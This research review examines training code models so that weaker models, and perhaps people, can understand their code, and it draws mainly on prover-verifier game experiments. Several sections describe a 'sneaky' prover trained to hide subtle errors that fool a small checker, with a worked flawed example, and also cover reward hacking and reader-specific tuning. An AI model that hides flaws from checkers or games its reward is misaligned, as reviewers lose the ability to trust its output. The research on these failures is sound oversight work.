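# Training code models to write code that weaker models can understand, as a route to code people can understand

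## The proposal and the terms it needs

A code model is a language model that writes computer programs. Developers train code models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number called the reward, and an update makes high-scoring attempts more likely. For code, the reward usually comes from running tests, so it measures whether a program works but not whether anyone can understand it.

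One proposal adds a second part to the reward. A smaller or less capable model, the weaker reader, receives the program and must explain, verify or modify it. The model that wrote the program, the writer, gets a higher reward when the weaker reader succeeds. The hope is that the code will also become more legible to people. Legibility means how easily and correctly a given reader, human or model, can understand or check an output.

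### How tests train a code model

Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, describe a typical procedure. The writer gets a written problem that comes with a set of tests, and produces a group of candidate programs. A computer runs the tests on each one, and the share that a program passes becomes its reward. The training algorithm then compares each program with the rest of its group:

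advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

A positive advantage makes the writer more likely to produce that program again, and a negative one makes it less likely to. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) identifies functional correctness as the shared design choice in rewards for writing code from plain-language descriptions, because behaviour defines success in that task and is fairly easy to observe by running the program. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) compares five reward signals, none of which depends on a reader: format, syntax, static checking (analysis without running the program), similarity to a reference solution, and execution.

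Here is a function that returns the number of days in a month:

```python
def days_in_month(year, month):
    if month == 2:
        is_leap = year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)
        return 29 if is_leap else 28
    if month in (4, 6, 9, 11):
        return 30
    return 31
```

And here is another:

```python
def days_in_month(y, m):
    return 30 + (m + m // 8) % 2 - (m == 2) * (2 - (not y % (16 if not y % 25 else 4)))
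```

Both versions give 29 for February 2000, 28 for February 1900, 30 for any April and 31 for any December. They agree on every valid month and year, so tests of behaviour can't tell them apart and both get full reward. If every program in a group passes, each reward equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero and the update favours neither version.

### Why reading has become the bottleneck

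Obscure code does the most harm when reviewers are short of time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026, using data on 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues can review before the changes are merged into the shared code. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026 output per developer had about doubled, and roughly 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI authorship.

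The volume of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a review comment written by a person fell from about 39% to about 21%. The share with automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%.

The share of changes that developers later reverted stayed flat, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But He and colleagues did not measure maintainability, and they studied a single company with an unlimited budget for AI tools. Their figures on effort per change are mixed. After the mandate, and adjusting for size, AI-labelled pull requests took about 20% longer from first human review to merging than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, but they went through no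 more rounds of review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code.

These figures show that people now have less attention to give each change, so code that is equally obscure probably does more damage than it used to. They don't show that the code was hard to read. Separate evidence suggests that coding assistants weaken developers' understanding of their own projects.

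### The reward in one line

The proposal comes down to this:

reward = C + λ × S

C is correctness as the tests measure it, S is the weaker reader's success with the program on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ is a weight the designer chooses. Suppose the weaker reader correctly answers nine in ten questions about the first version of `days_in_month` and five in ten about the second. With λ at 0.5, the first version earns 1.45 and the second earns 1.25, so the update now favors the first.

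If C is 1 for a program that passes every test and 0 for any other, a weight λ below 1 ensures that every working program scores higher than every broken one. Giving partial credit for correctness or raising λ to 1 or more removes that guarantee. Robeyns and Aitchison gave code quality a weight of 0.5, correctness 0.3 and format 0.2. With those weights, a flawlessly written program that fails every test can outscore a working one with many flaws. Two of the three models they trained were more accurate than their counterparts trained without the quality reward, one slightly and one clearly. The smallest was less accurate, passing 22% of tests, compared with 31% without the reward.

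S depends on the reader task, that is, on what the weaker reader has to do with the code:

- To explain a program, the weaker reader states what it does, and a check compares the statement with the program's real behaviour.
- To verify it, the weaker reader judges whether the program is correct, and has to reject faulty programs as well as accept sound ones.
- To modify it, the weaker reader makes a requested change, and fresh tests show whether the altered program works.

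A request to adapt `days_in_month` to the Julian calendar, in which every fourth year is a leap year, shows how much the third task can depend on legibility. The reader only has to delete one condition in the first version, but in the second it must first work out what 25 and 16 are for. Modification can also expose faults that the original tests miss. In one case from *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026), a coding agent had to make a scheduling module run under Python 3. Its version lacked a module-wide alias that the human developers' version had and that later commits relied on. When the agent then made an unrelated change, 8 of 10 tests failed if it started from its own earlier version, but it did not have this problem when it started from the developers' version.

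### Why the reader is a model, and a weak one

People could supply S themselves, but training requires reading too many programs. A run that samples eight programs for each of 10,000 problems yields 80,000 programs, which would take one person about 2,700 hours to read at two minutes each. A small model can read them while the training runs. A common shortcut is to collect people's rankings of programs and train a reward model to imitate them, as the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes, but those rankings show which code people like, not whether they could work with it.

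*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives three reasons for using small models in place of people. First, models already help judge other models' outputs, and this scales better than human judgement alone. Second, researchers can vary the gap in ability between writer and reader and see how legibility changes. Third, when people can give only limited feedback on very capable systems, making outputs checkable by less capable models may help people check them too.

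The reader's weakness matters as much as its price. A reader as strong as the writer might easily decode the one-line `days_in_month`. S would then be the same for both versions, and the extra term would have no effect.

### Proxy rewards and how they fail

S is a proxy reward, a quantity that a computer can measure in place of something it can't. Test results are also a proxy, in their case for correctness. Optimising a proxy changes the relation that made it useful. He et al. cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops measuring well once it becomes a target. They found little sign that developers had gamed the pull-request count, since the median change grew from 35 lines to 61 instead of shrinking. But the count reflected only the gain in speed, not the decline in human review.

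Suppose the weaker reader's success is S = h + m, where h is whatever makes a program easy for people and m is whatever helps only that model. Across ordinary programs, a high S suggests a high h. But choosing programs for their high S also selects for high m. If h and m are independent and vary in the same way, then on average half of the amount by which S exceeds its mean comes from m. Training goes further than choosing because it changes what the writer produces. If m is easier to raise than h, S can keep rising while h stays the same or falls. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

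Models can exploit even simple rewards. In preliminary work for *COBALT* (2026), a method for training models to write code over several turns, the share of tests passed was a bad reward because models learned to keep generating partly correct programs. A proxy can also fail by leaving something out. *Decomposer* (Kim, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) trained models to turn recorded notes into short programs that play the same music. When the reward measured only how well the output matched the original notes, the programs matched well but were often verbose and close to note-by-note transcription. Adding a readability score at half weight made the code more abstract and editable but somewhat reduced accuracy.

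### Two rival predictions

The first prediction is that code written to be clear to a small model will also be clearer to people, because misleading names, long chains of dependent steps and unexplained constants ought to trouble any reader with limited capacity. The best support comes from mathematics, where Kirchner and colleagues found that training a model against a small checker also made its solutions easier for people to judge.

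The second prediction is reader-specific tuning, in which the weaker reader's success rises because the writer has picked up that model's habits, and people gain nothing. An experiment by West, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Tandem Training for Language Models*, illustrates both outcomes. During training on grade-school mathematics, a frozen weaker model took over from the stronger one at random words, and only solutions that still ended in the right answer counted. The stronger model had been using a special bracket notation in 99% of its answers. Within 20 updates the notation was gone, while accuracy fell from 39% to 33%. The same training without the weaker model left the notation at 99%, so the weaker model caused the change. Most people would welcome that change, but when the weaker model worked in Bulgarian, the stronger one switched from English to Bulgarian within 80 updates,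 which doesn't help an English speaker. West and colleagues also warn that "private codes" could emerge if both models train together.

Other evidence gives the second prediction some support. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave weaker models partial reasoning from 12 stronger ones and measured how often the weaker models reached the right answer. The most helpful reasoning came from Kimi-K2-Thinking, which ranked tenth of the 12 for brevity and eleventh for avoiding repetition, so reasoning that helps a weaker model may be tiring for a person to read. For code, *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) reports that three frontier models agreed with people's readability ratings significantly less than a matched human baseline did. This result bears on the proposal only indirectly, because the models were strong and gave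 ratings instead of attempting a task. *On Behavioral Alignment of Model-Code and Human-Code Understandability via Behavioral Proxies* (2026) studies the more closely related question of whether people understand the same code that models do.

A held-out reader, meaning a model that played no part in training, can detect the crudest tuning, but only a test with people can decide between the predictions. Roytburg and colleagues found that two different weak models ranked the 12 sources of reasoning almost identically (a correlation of 0.90), so models may well share habits that people lack.

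### What researchers have tried on code

As of December 2026 there appears to be no published experiment that trains a code model on a weaker reader's success and then tests whether people understand the code better. The literature is large and one may exist unnoticed. The nearest experiments each lack a piece:

| Experiment | What the model wrote | Source of the legibility reward | Test with people |
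|---|---|---|---|
| Kirchner and colleagues | Mathematics solutions | A smaller model judging correctness | Judging correctness |
| West and colleagues | Mathematics solutions | A weaker model carrying on the solution | None |
| Kim and colleagues | Music programs | A model judge with a 12-item checklist | None reported |
| Robeyns and Aitchison | Python programs | Static analysers | Choosing the better of two programs |

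A later variant of the mathematics work, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), lists evaluation with people among its future directions.

Robeyns and Aitchison come closest on code. They use static analysers to flag problems such as unused imports, missing documentation and excessive branching, and they lower the model's reward as the flags accumulate. Annotators who did not know which model had written which program preferred the quality-trained model's program in 78.6% of 159 pairs. This is good evidence that an automatic reward can lead a model to write code people prefer. But the annotators' only instruction was to click on the snippet they thought was of higher quality, and someone can prefer tidy code with type hints without being any better at predicting what it does.

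## What training for a small checker did to mathematics solutions

The best evidence for the proposal is the mathematics experiment by Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI. The writer solved grade-school problems, and the weaker reader, here called the checker, only had to verify the solutions.

### The game behind the method

The basic design comes from *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), which described a game between a powerful but untrustworthy neural network, the prover, and a trustworthy but limited one, the verifier. Both receive a yes-or-no question, the prover sends a message about it, and the verifier answers. The verifier is rewarded for answering correctly, while the prover is rewarded whenever the verifier answers "yes", even if the correct answer is "no". An honest message therefore helps both networks when the correct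 answer is "yes". When it is "no", the prover can gain only by misleading the verifier, so the verifier does better if it relies on a message only as far as it can check it.

Two properties from the theory of interactive proofs define success in this game:

- Completeness: when the right answer is yes, some prover can always convince the verifier of it.
- Soundness: when the right answer is no, no prover can trick the verifier into answering yes.

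Whether the game leads there depends on the order in which the networks commit to a strategy, meaning a whole way of playing rather than a single message. If the prover commits first, its best strategy is to send messages that reveal nothing about the answer, because the verifier would use any information in them. If the verifier sees the question before it commits, it can choose an answer that suits that question, give it regardless of the message, and never learn to check anything. If both commit at once, they can get stuck with a verifier that ignores every message, since neither network can fix this alone.

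Anil and colleagues proved that these problems disappear when the verifier commits to its strategy first and the question comes afterwards. The stable outcome of such a game is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the leader, here the verifier, has the best strategy given that the follower will respond as well as it can. In this game, the networks are at a Stackelberg equilibrium exactly when they have a complete and sound way of communicating.

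The proof assumes that a perfect verifier exists among the strategies the network could adopt. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) showed that the result fails without that assumption, when the verifier may answer partly at random and make some errors. In the paper's counterexample, the verifier must tell whether a number from 0 to 3 is odd. A reliable protocol exists, but if 3 makes up at least a third of the cases, the equilibrium is an unreliable protocol instead. The verifier says yes too readily because the gain from being right about 3 outweighs the loss from errors on other numbers.

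Anil and colleagues tested the game only on toy problems. In one, the verifier had to name the colour of a plus sign in a 10-by-10 grid, but it could see only part of the grid and relied on the prover to direct it to the right part. After training, the researchers froze the verifier and kept optimising the prover's messages to deceive it. At least 99% of the verifier's yes answers were still right. When they did the same to a verifier trained with a purely cooperative prover, none of its yes answers were right. They also suggested that a verifier with limits like those of human perception might lead provers to produce proofs that people can interpret. Kirchner and colleagues took up this hope.

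### Completeness and soundness for written solutions

A mathematics problem has many possible answers, so the writer has to choose one as well as argue for it. The checker reads the problem x and a solution z and returns a score v(x, z) between 0 and 1, its estimate that the answer is correct. Kirchner and colleagues define the two properties as follows:

- Completeness: for every problem, the writer's solution is correct and the checker gives it a score of 1.
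- Soundness: for every problem, the checker gives a score of 0 to any incorrect solution that a writer from the same model family could produce.

The soundness condition covers only one family of models because the goal is to decide whether to trust outputs from a system of a known size, design and training method.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* objects that this version of completeness mixes up checkability with correctness. A writer that fails on half its problems would not count as complete, even if its solutions to the rest were perfectly checkable. The objection also matters for code, because tests already measure correctness separately and the reader's success should measure something else.

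Kirchner and colleagues prove a theorem similar to the earlier one, that an equilibrium is equivalent to completeness and soundness if the checker commits first. They assume that the writer could be any fixed mapping from problems to solutions, and that every problem has at least one correct and one incorrect solution. The reward must rank every solution that fits the writer's assigned role above every solution that doesn't, and rank the fitting ones by how convincing they are. The proof also assumes that the checker's error at equilibrium is zero.

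Real models don't meet these conditions. Language models sample their outputs at random and can represent only some of the possible mappings, and training finds at best an approximate equilibrium near where it started. A small checker also makes mistakes, and the method depends on the checker being small. So the theorem is a reason to design the game this way, but it doesn't guarantee that the game will work. In their experiments, the researchers looked for weaker properties: the writer is usually correct, the checker accepts most of its correct solutions, and a limited set of attacks seldom gets a wrong solution accepted.

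### A round of training

The writer and the checker both came from the GPT-4 family and started with light training on mathematical text, including proofs and derivations written by people. In the main run, the checker used about a thousandth of the writer's pretraining compute. The researchers took a standard set of grade-school word problems and added 100,000 synthetic ones. They gave half the problems to each model so that the two never trained on the same one.

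Each round starts with the checker, which learns from pairs of solutions to the same problem, one correct and one incorrect. In practice its scores can be any number, positive or negative. If the correct solution scores V₁ and the incorrect one V₂, the checker's implied probability of having ranked them correctly is

1 / (1 + e^−(V₁ − V₂))

and training pushes this probability up. Scores of 2 and 1 give 0.73, and scores of 2 and −1 give 0.95. The solutions come from the starting writer and from the writers of all earlier rounds, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from each. A trick that fooled the checker in one round is therefore among its training examples in the next.

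The writer then trains by reinforcement learning against the fixed checker, and its prompt assigns it one of two roles at random. It is rewarded in both roles for solutions that convince the checker, but they must be correct in the helpful role and incorrect in the sneaky role. The sneaky prompt includes instructions to introduce a subtle flaw that changes the answer and not to point it out. A single model plays both roles, so whatever it learns in one can affect the other. In the main run, this phase ended when the checker scored the incorrect sneaky solutions as high as the correct helpful ones.

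Both models then return to their starting weights, and only the collection of solutions for training the checker carries over. The round 5 writer is therefore the original model, trained afresh against a checker that was trained on more tricks than the round 4 checker.

Incorrect solutions written in the sneaky role show what the checker has learned to catch. One from early in round 1 answers a question about unsold lemonade by speculating about the seller's relatives. One from late in round 3 calculates how much each of two flatmates owes for paint to cover 1,150 square feet, when a gallon costs 50 dollars and covers 400 square feet. Its only error is to give 1,150 / 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, which raises the number of gallons from three to four and each flatmate's share from 75 dollars to 100.

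Kirchner and colleagues found the same trend when they had GPT-4 rate short portions of the sneaky solutions. The average rating rose from round to round while the lowest rating in each solution stayed very low, so the flaws were increasingly confined to one place.

### Three ways to reward the writer

Kirchner and colleagues tried three formulas for the writer's reward. The most effective, signed relative convincingness, compares each solution's checker score with the batch average. A solution at or below the average gets a reward of −1, whether it is correct or not. A solution above the average gets the difference between its score and the average if it fits the role, and the negative of that difference if it doesn't.

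The second formula, correctness-gated convincingness, gives the plain checker score to solutions that fit the role and a fixed penalty of −2 to all others. The third gives the checker score to every solution and uses no roles. The researchers call training with it "iterative goodharting", after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once it is used as a target.

Suppose the writer produces four solutions to one problem and the checker scores them 2, 1, 0 and −1. The average is 0.5, and the rewards are:

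| Solution | Checker score | Centred score | Signed relative, helpful role | Signed relative, sneaky role | Correctness-gated, helpful role | Convincingness only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −2 | 1 |
| Correct | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | −1 | −1.5 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 |

Under signed relative convincingness in the helpful role, the correct solution with a checker score of 0 earns −1 and the wrong solution with a score of 1 earns −0.5, so a correct but unconvincing solution ranks below a wrong but fairly convincing one. This happens only when the wrong solution's centred score is between 0 and 1. A wrong solution with a centred score of 1.5 would earn −1.5 and rank last.

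The reward C + λ × S, with λ below 1 and C either 0 or 1, never ranks a convincing solution that doesn't fit the role above an unconvincing one that does, and the theorem's conditions forbid that ranking. The researchers accepted it because they wanted to prioritize convincingness, and they found that this helped training converge.

The correctness-gated reward ranks correct solutions above incorrect ones, but training with it went worse. The sneaky role's accuracy fell quickly, while its solutions became convincing only slowly. The checker was easier to fool in the third round than in the first.

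Kirchner and colleagues suspect the two roles soon settled into different styles, so the checker could recognise the style instead of checking the mathematics. The flat −1 may help by first teaching both roles to be more convincing than average. But the researchers did little tuning for the correctness-gated reward and never showed people the solutions it produced, so their legibility is unknown.

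A reward that always puts working programs first is the natural choice for a code model, but in this experiment the reward of that kind trained poorly. The difficulty arose, though, in a game with a sneaky role and a checker that kept learning. A frozen reader that only has to explain or modify code would not be given code in two competing styles.

### How hard the checker became to fool

Kirchner and colleagues tested the checkers by training new writers solely to deceive them. These attackers shared no weights with a helpful writer, so training in a helpful role could not limit their ability to deceive. The researchers ran attacks with all three rewards and counted the training steps each attacker needed to succeed. That number generally rose from round to round. After the initial round, checkers with a hundredth of the writer's compute withstood every attack for the full 8,000 steps. Checkers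 with a thousandth of the writer's compute remained vulnerable to two of the three attacks until round 4.

In a second test, the checker had to pick the best of many solutions from that round's helpful writer, half of them correct. Its choice was correct more often in later rounds. Because half the solutions were wrong in every round, the improvement can't come simply from the writer making fewer mistakes.

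Soundness, however, is a claim about every possible writer in the family, and the researchers note that no simple test can establish it. Their attackers had a limited budget and the same kind of training as the writer.

### Which checker sizes worked

Training followed the same pattern when the checker had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the writer's compute. When it had only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable, and the writer ended up weak and its solutions hard to read. One solution to a problem about the age of a girl's father repeatedly defines "useful notations" and concludes that "he paid a total of 385 dollars".

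When the checker was as large as the writer, the writer's solutions became accurate but hard to read, and the checker did not become more robust from one round to the next.

Kirchner and colleagues offer an explanation for each failure. A checker can be too weak to verify the solutions at all. If it closely resembles the writer, its mistakes are easier for the writer to predict and exploit. They also say that poor settings might be to blame, since they tuned the mixture of old and new solutions only for the checker with a thousandth of the writer's compute and reused it for the other sizes.

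These ratios may not carry over to code. They are compute ratios within one model family, measured on easy problems, and whether a checker can follow a solution depends on the difficulty of the material as well as the gap between writer and checker. The main human study covered only one pairing, with a checker a thousandth the size of the writer. The results for other sizes in the workable range concern training dynamics and robustness, not people.

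### What people could judge

Kirchner and colleagues ran two studies with paid contractors. The first was a pilot, and they describe its design flaws openly. The second was larger and is their main study.

| | Main study | Pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 75, four of them later excluded | 10 |
| Time per solution | 45 seconds | 1 minute |
| Order | Solutions assigned at random | Earliest rounds first, over about a month |
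| Source of the solutions | Starting model, correctness-only training, helpful role | Sneaky role, convincingness-only training, training with a checker as large as the writer |

The main study collected 15,983 judgments, or more than 200 per person. Judges read a problem and a proposed solution, then decided whether the whole solution was valid. They could not use a calculator or scratch paper and were told to overlook clumsy language. Each person worked for at most four hours in total and never learned whether their verdicts were right. The researchers excluded four people whose verdicts were no better than guessing. They also dropped about a third of the problems in each round because a model's 128 attempts were all correct or all incorrect. The results therefore leave out the problems that were easiest and hardest for a model.

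For comparison, the researchers also trained the writer by rewarding only correct answers. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways. Later in training, they became largely unintelligible while still reaching the right answers. Judges could reliably tell whether the starting model's solutions were correct, but they were slower and less accurate with the trained model's solutions. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary for general readers, reports that they made nearly twice as many errors. The decline was worst on problems the model couldn't solve reliably, where human checking matters most.

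Training with the checker avoided this decline. As the rounds progressed, judges assessed the helpful role's solutions more accurately and faster. By the last round, the solutions were as legible as the starting model's and correct much more often. On these measures, legibility to a small model carried over to people.

A judge with 45 seconds to check a long solution may fail because of its length, even if each line is clear. The correctness-only solutions eventually grew to the maximum length, and accuracy collapsed. Part of the difference between the two kinds of training may therefore be a difference in length. Length would still matter to a busy reviewer, but it is a different problem from obscurity, and removing repetition might be an easier fix.

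The pilot's results deserve less weight because its judges saw the rounds in order, so practice or fatigue could have changed their accuracy. The pilot is the only source for the abstract's claim that people's accuracy on sneaky solutions fell as training went on. Practice should have made judges better over the month, so it can't explain the decline, but fatigue could. GPT-4's ratings of the sneaky solutions are consistent with the pilot, but they show only that the flaws became more localised, not that people missed them more often.

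The human test of training for convincingness alone also comes from the pilot. That training had no roles, and each round continued until the writer had learned to score well with fewer than 20% of its answers correct. The checkers became more robust, and those with 0.3% to 1% of the writer's compute benefited most. But people's accuracy in judging the solutions did not improve by a statistically significant amount between earlier and later rounds.

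The pilot had ten judges and a flawed order, so it could have missed a real gain. It still gives some reason to doubt that a high score from a model is enough, and it is the only human evidence on what happens without the two roles. The finding that solutions were hard for people when the checker was as large as the writer also comes from the pilot, so it rests on weak data.

### The price in accuracy

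Training with the checker improved accuracy over the starting model by half as much as training for correctness alone, according to OpenAI's summary. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* reports final accuracies of about 60% with the checker and 80% for correctness alone. Together, these figures would mean that the starting model solved roughly 40% of the problems.

Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. The term follows Leike (2022), whose *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* defines a performance tax as the drop in a model's ability caused by making it safer or better behaved. Leike also proposes measuring the tax by the extra computing needed to recover the lost performance. If a model must attempt every problem twice and keep the better attempt to do so, the tax is 100%. Nobody has reported the mathematics result as an amount of extra computing.

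*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* ran a similar game with small open models and again found a legibility tax, this time a larger one. Training for correctness alone raised accuracy from 9.6% to 57.0%, while the game raised it to only 22.3%.

One cause may be that the model works out the answer in the same text that has to persuade the checker, so any pressure on the form of that text can disturb the reasoning. Kirchner and colleagues think their measurement may overstate the conflict for this reason. Later work uses a second model to rewrite finished solutions.

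Findings from other studies differ on how general the conflict is. Among the 12 reasoning models that Roytburg and colleagues compared, more accurate models tended to produce reasoning that was less useful to weaker ones (a correlation of −0.39). The most accurate, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked eleventh for usefulness. But the models differ in many ways, and none had been trained to be useful to a weaker model.

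Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, trained for something similar. They cut a model's reasoning short and rewarded the model when another model could complete the rest correctly. Average accuracy went up, and the model needed fewer training steps to match the ordinary method. This shows that a model can learn to write for another model without becoming less accurate, but the result may not extend to training for checkability, because the reward involved no sneaky role and the other model didn't judge finished solutions.

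### Why legibility stopped at the starting level

The helpful solutions from the last round were only as legible as the starting model's. People had written some of the mathematics that the starting model learned from, so training with the checker may have done little more than keep the writer close to a style it already had.

The training objective subtracts a small penalty that grows as the writer's output probabilities move away from those of the starting model, a distance known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This penalty can't by itself explain why solutions stayed legible when the writer was trained with the checker, because correctness-only training used the same penalty at the same strength and its solutions still became unintelligible.

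Training may have changed the correctness-only model more than the one trained with the checker. Training with the checker reset the writer to its starting weights every round, while the correctness-only run had no resets, and judges saw its solutions after 3,000 and 7,000 steps. Kirchner and colleagues concede that they could have stopped that run earlier, when the model was less accurate but easier to read, and that they knew of no principled way to choose when to stop. They do not compare the two methods at equal accuracy. If a correctness-only model with 60% accuracy turned out to be just as legible as the checker-trained one, stopping early could have achieved the same result as training with the checker.

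The comparison between rounds is better evidence that the checker made solutions more legible. Every round began from the same weights with the same penalty, and the only planned difference was the checker's training data. In later rounds, the sneaky role needed more steps to succeed, which gave the writers more opportunity to drift from their starting weights, but their solutions were still more legible. The improved checker is the most likely reason.

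Each round starts afresh, with a writer as legible as the starting model. Training made the writer less legible in the early rounds, but by the last round it lost almost no legibility, because the checker had learned to prevent the loss. A graph of legibility over the five rounds therefore rises because later writers lost less, though it suggests that a single writer kept getting clearer.

The checker could also have introduced human style, since it too had trained on mathematics written by people and saw the starting writer's solutions in every round. A run without the special mathematical tuning showed similar training dynamics, but the researchers report no human test of it. Another possibility is that the judges had little room to improve. They already did well on the starting model's solutions, which were short answers to easy problems, so their verdicts might not have reflected a further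 gain in clarity.

Work on reasoning models offers a partial parallel, since it also relied on a readable starting point and added pressure to stay near it. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero reasoned well, but its output was hard to read and mixed languages. The developers therefore trained the next model on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning before reinforcement learning, and then trained it for consistent language as well as performance.

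How illegible such models become is less certain. Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, found nonsensical phrases and random words in the reasoning of R1, R1-Zero and QwQ. But when *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* repeated the R1 test through a different hosting service, the average illegibility score was 2.30 instead of 4.30. Some of the illegibility may therefore come from how a service runs the model.

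If code behaves like mathematics in this respect, including a weaker reader in training could keep a model's programs from becoming harder to follow as it trains on tests. That would be useful because the model's original style comes from a great deal of code written by people. Making programs clearer than that style would be a further step, and the mathematics experiment gives no example of such an improvement.

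### From solutions to programs

Kirchner and colleagues illustrate the legibility problem with a sorting program that is short and fast but unclear, but they did not experiment on code and leave that to future work. Their method needs a known right answer for every training problem. Tests can provide this for many programs, but only for the behaviour they cover. The method also needs material that a writer can justify in words. In the mathematics experiment, the output was itself the explanation. Code also has to run, and a writer can explain it in comments without making it simpler.

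The experiment used a single set of grade-school math problems with fairly standard solutions. Each solution is a short chain of steps that a judge can follow in less than a minute. By contrast, a change to a large program may depend on files the reviewer hasn't opened, and it can fail even if no single line is wrong.

The judges' task was also narrow. They gave a verdict on each solution but did not have to explain it, repair it or use its method on another problem. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that this is only one way to measure legibility, and that for code, legibility also includes being able to trace a program's execution, find its bugs and summarise its purpose.

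## Deciding how people's understanding of code will be tested

The weaker model can succeed more often without people understanding the code any better, so researchers need a separate test with people. They should choose this test before they train the code model.

Understanding can be measured in many ways, and a team that picks a measure after seeing the results can usually find one that makes the training look successful. If the training has no effect on people's understanding and the team tries 14 independent measures, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%.

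Planning the test in advance also helps keep it separate from the reward. If the weaker model's task is to predict outputs, the code model may learn to add comments that list sample outputs. People asked about the same inputs would then score well without understanding the code. To prevent this, researchers can draw the test inputs after the code model has written its programs, and give people at least one task that the weaker model never had.

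### What researchers can measure

A comprehension measure combines a task with something to record, usually correctness, time or an opinion. *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies* (Arvan, De Silva and colleagues, 2026) updated a survey of the field to March 2026 and counted 37 studies that asked comprehension questions, 30 that had people work out a program's output and 25 that had them summarise code. Only nine had people find a bug, and four had them extend the code.

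Output prediction is the easiest task to score, because running the program gives the right answer. The inputs need to be chosen so that people can't answer without reading the code. Anyone who knows the calendar can say that `days_in_month` returns 28 for February 1900 without reading the function. Month 13 makes a better question because the calendar has no month 13. The two versions of the function shown earlier return different values for it, 31 for the first and 30 for the second, so each program needs its own answer key.

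Comprehension questions can cover more, such as what would happen if someone deleted a line. But someone has to write them, and a question that suits one version of a program may make no sense for another. Summaries show whether a reader understands the code's purpose, but a descriptive function name can reveal it, and graders don't always agree. In the study by Arvan and colleagues, pairs of graders scored summaries from 1 to 5, and their agreement beyond chance was 0.57, where 1 is perfect.

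Bug finding is closer to what a reviewer does. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 35 participants looked for small deliberate changes, called mutations, in three kinds of code:

| Code | Mutations found | Average time per mutation |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the participant | 88.5% | 37 seconds |
| Produced with a language model | 80% | 60 seconds |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 109 seconds |

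Familiarity made a difference of more than 20 percentage points. Participants attributed about a third of what they found in the model-produced code to remembering the original. Everyone in a legibility trial should therefore be new to the code, because memory could otherwise hide the effect of how it is written.

Changing the code is the most realistic task. In the data behind *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), people made almost nine in ten of the later commits that modified code written by agents. Hidden tests can score each change, but a change takes a long time and yields only one result.

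### Which measures agree with experts

Nobody can observe understanding directly, so Arvan and colleagues compared the measures with the judgment of five professional software engineers. The engineers followed the Delphi procedure to rank eight Java methods by how hard they were to understand. They first ranked the methods alone and gave reasons, then read each other's anonymous reasons and ranked again. In the third round, they discussed the remaining disagreements on an anonymous forum. The engineers disagreed about 13 of the 28 pairs of methods in the first round and about four in the last.

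Next, 44 undergraduates read the same methods in a supervised laboratory. For each method they described what it did, predicted an output, answered a question about its syntax and rated its difficulty. This produced 14 measures, each of which put the eight methods in some order. The researchers compared these orders with the experts' order using Kendall's tau, which without ties is

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

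A tau of 1 means identical orders and −1 means reversed ones. The last column of this table follows from the formula:

| Measure | Tau | Pairs in the experts' order, out of 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to predict an output | 0.86 | 26 |
| The same, correct predictions only | 0.79 | 25 |
| Time to write a summary | 0.71 | 24 |
| Rating of the task's difficulty | 0.64 | 23 |
| Rating of the code's difficulty | 0.50 | 21 |
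| Reading time before the questions | 0.50 | 21 |
| Time to answer a syntax question | −0.21 | 11 |

Time was a better guide to how hard experts found a method than correctness on the same task. Correctness on syntax questions was the worst guide, with a tau of −0.37, so students were if anything more accurate about syntax in the methods that experts found harder. A question such as "how many loops are there?" evidently measures something other than understanding.

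Eight methods are enough to separate the top of this list from the bottom, but not to rank neighbouring measures. The best measure and the rating of task difficulty differ by only three pairs of methods. With eight methods, the tau of a measure unrelated to the experts' order would vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.29. Because the researchers tested 14 measures, a cautious reader might also multiply each p-value by 14, which would leave only the time to predict an output below the usual threshold of 0.05. The pattern held when the researchers used individual experts' rankings or combined them differently, but those checks all relied on the same eight methods.

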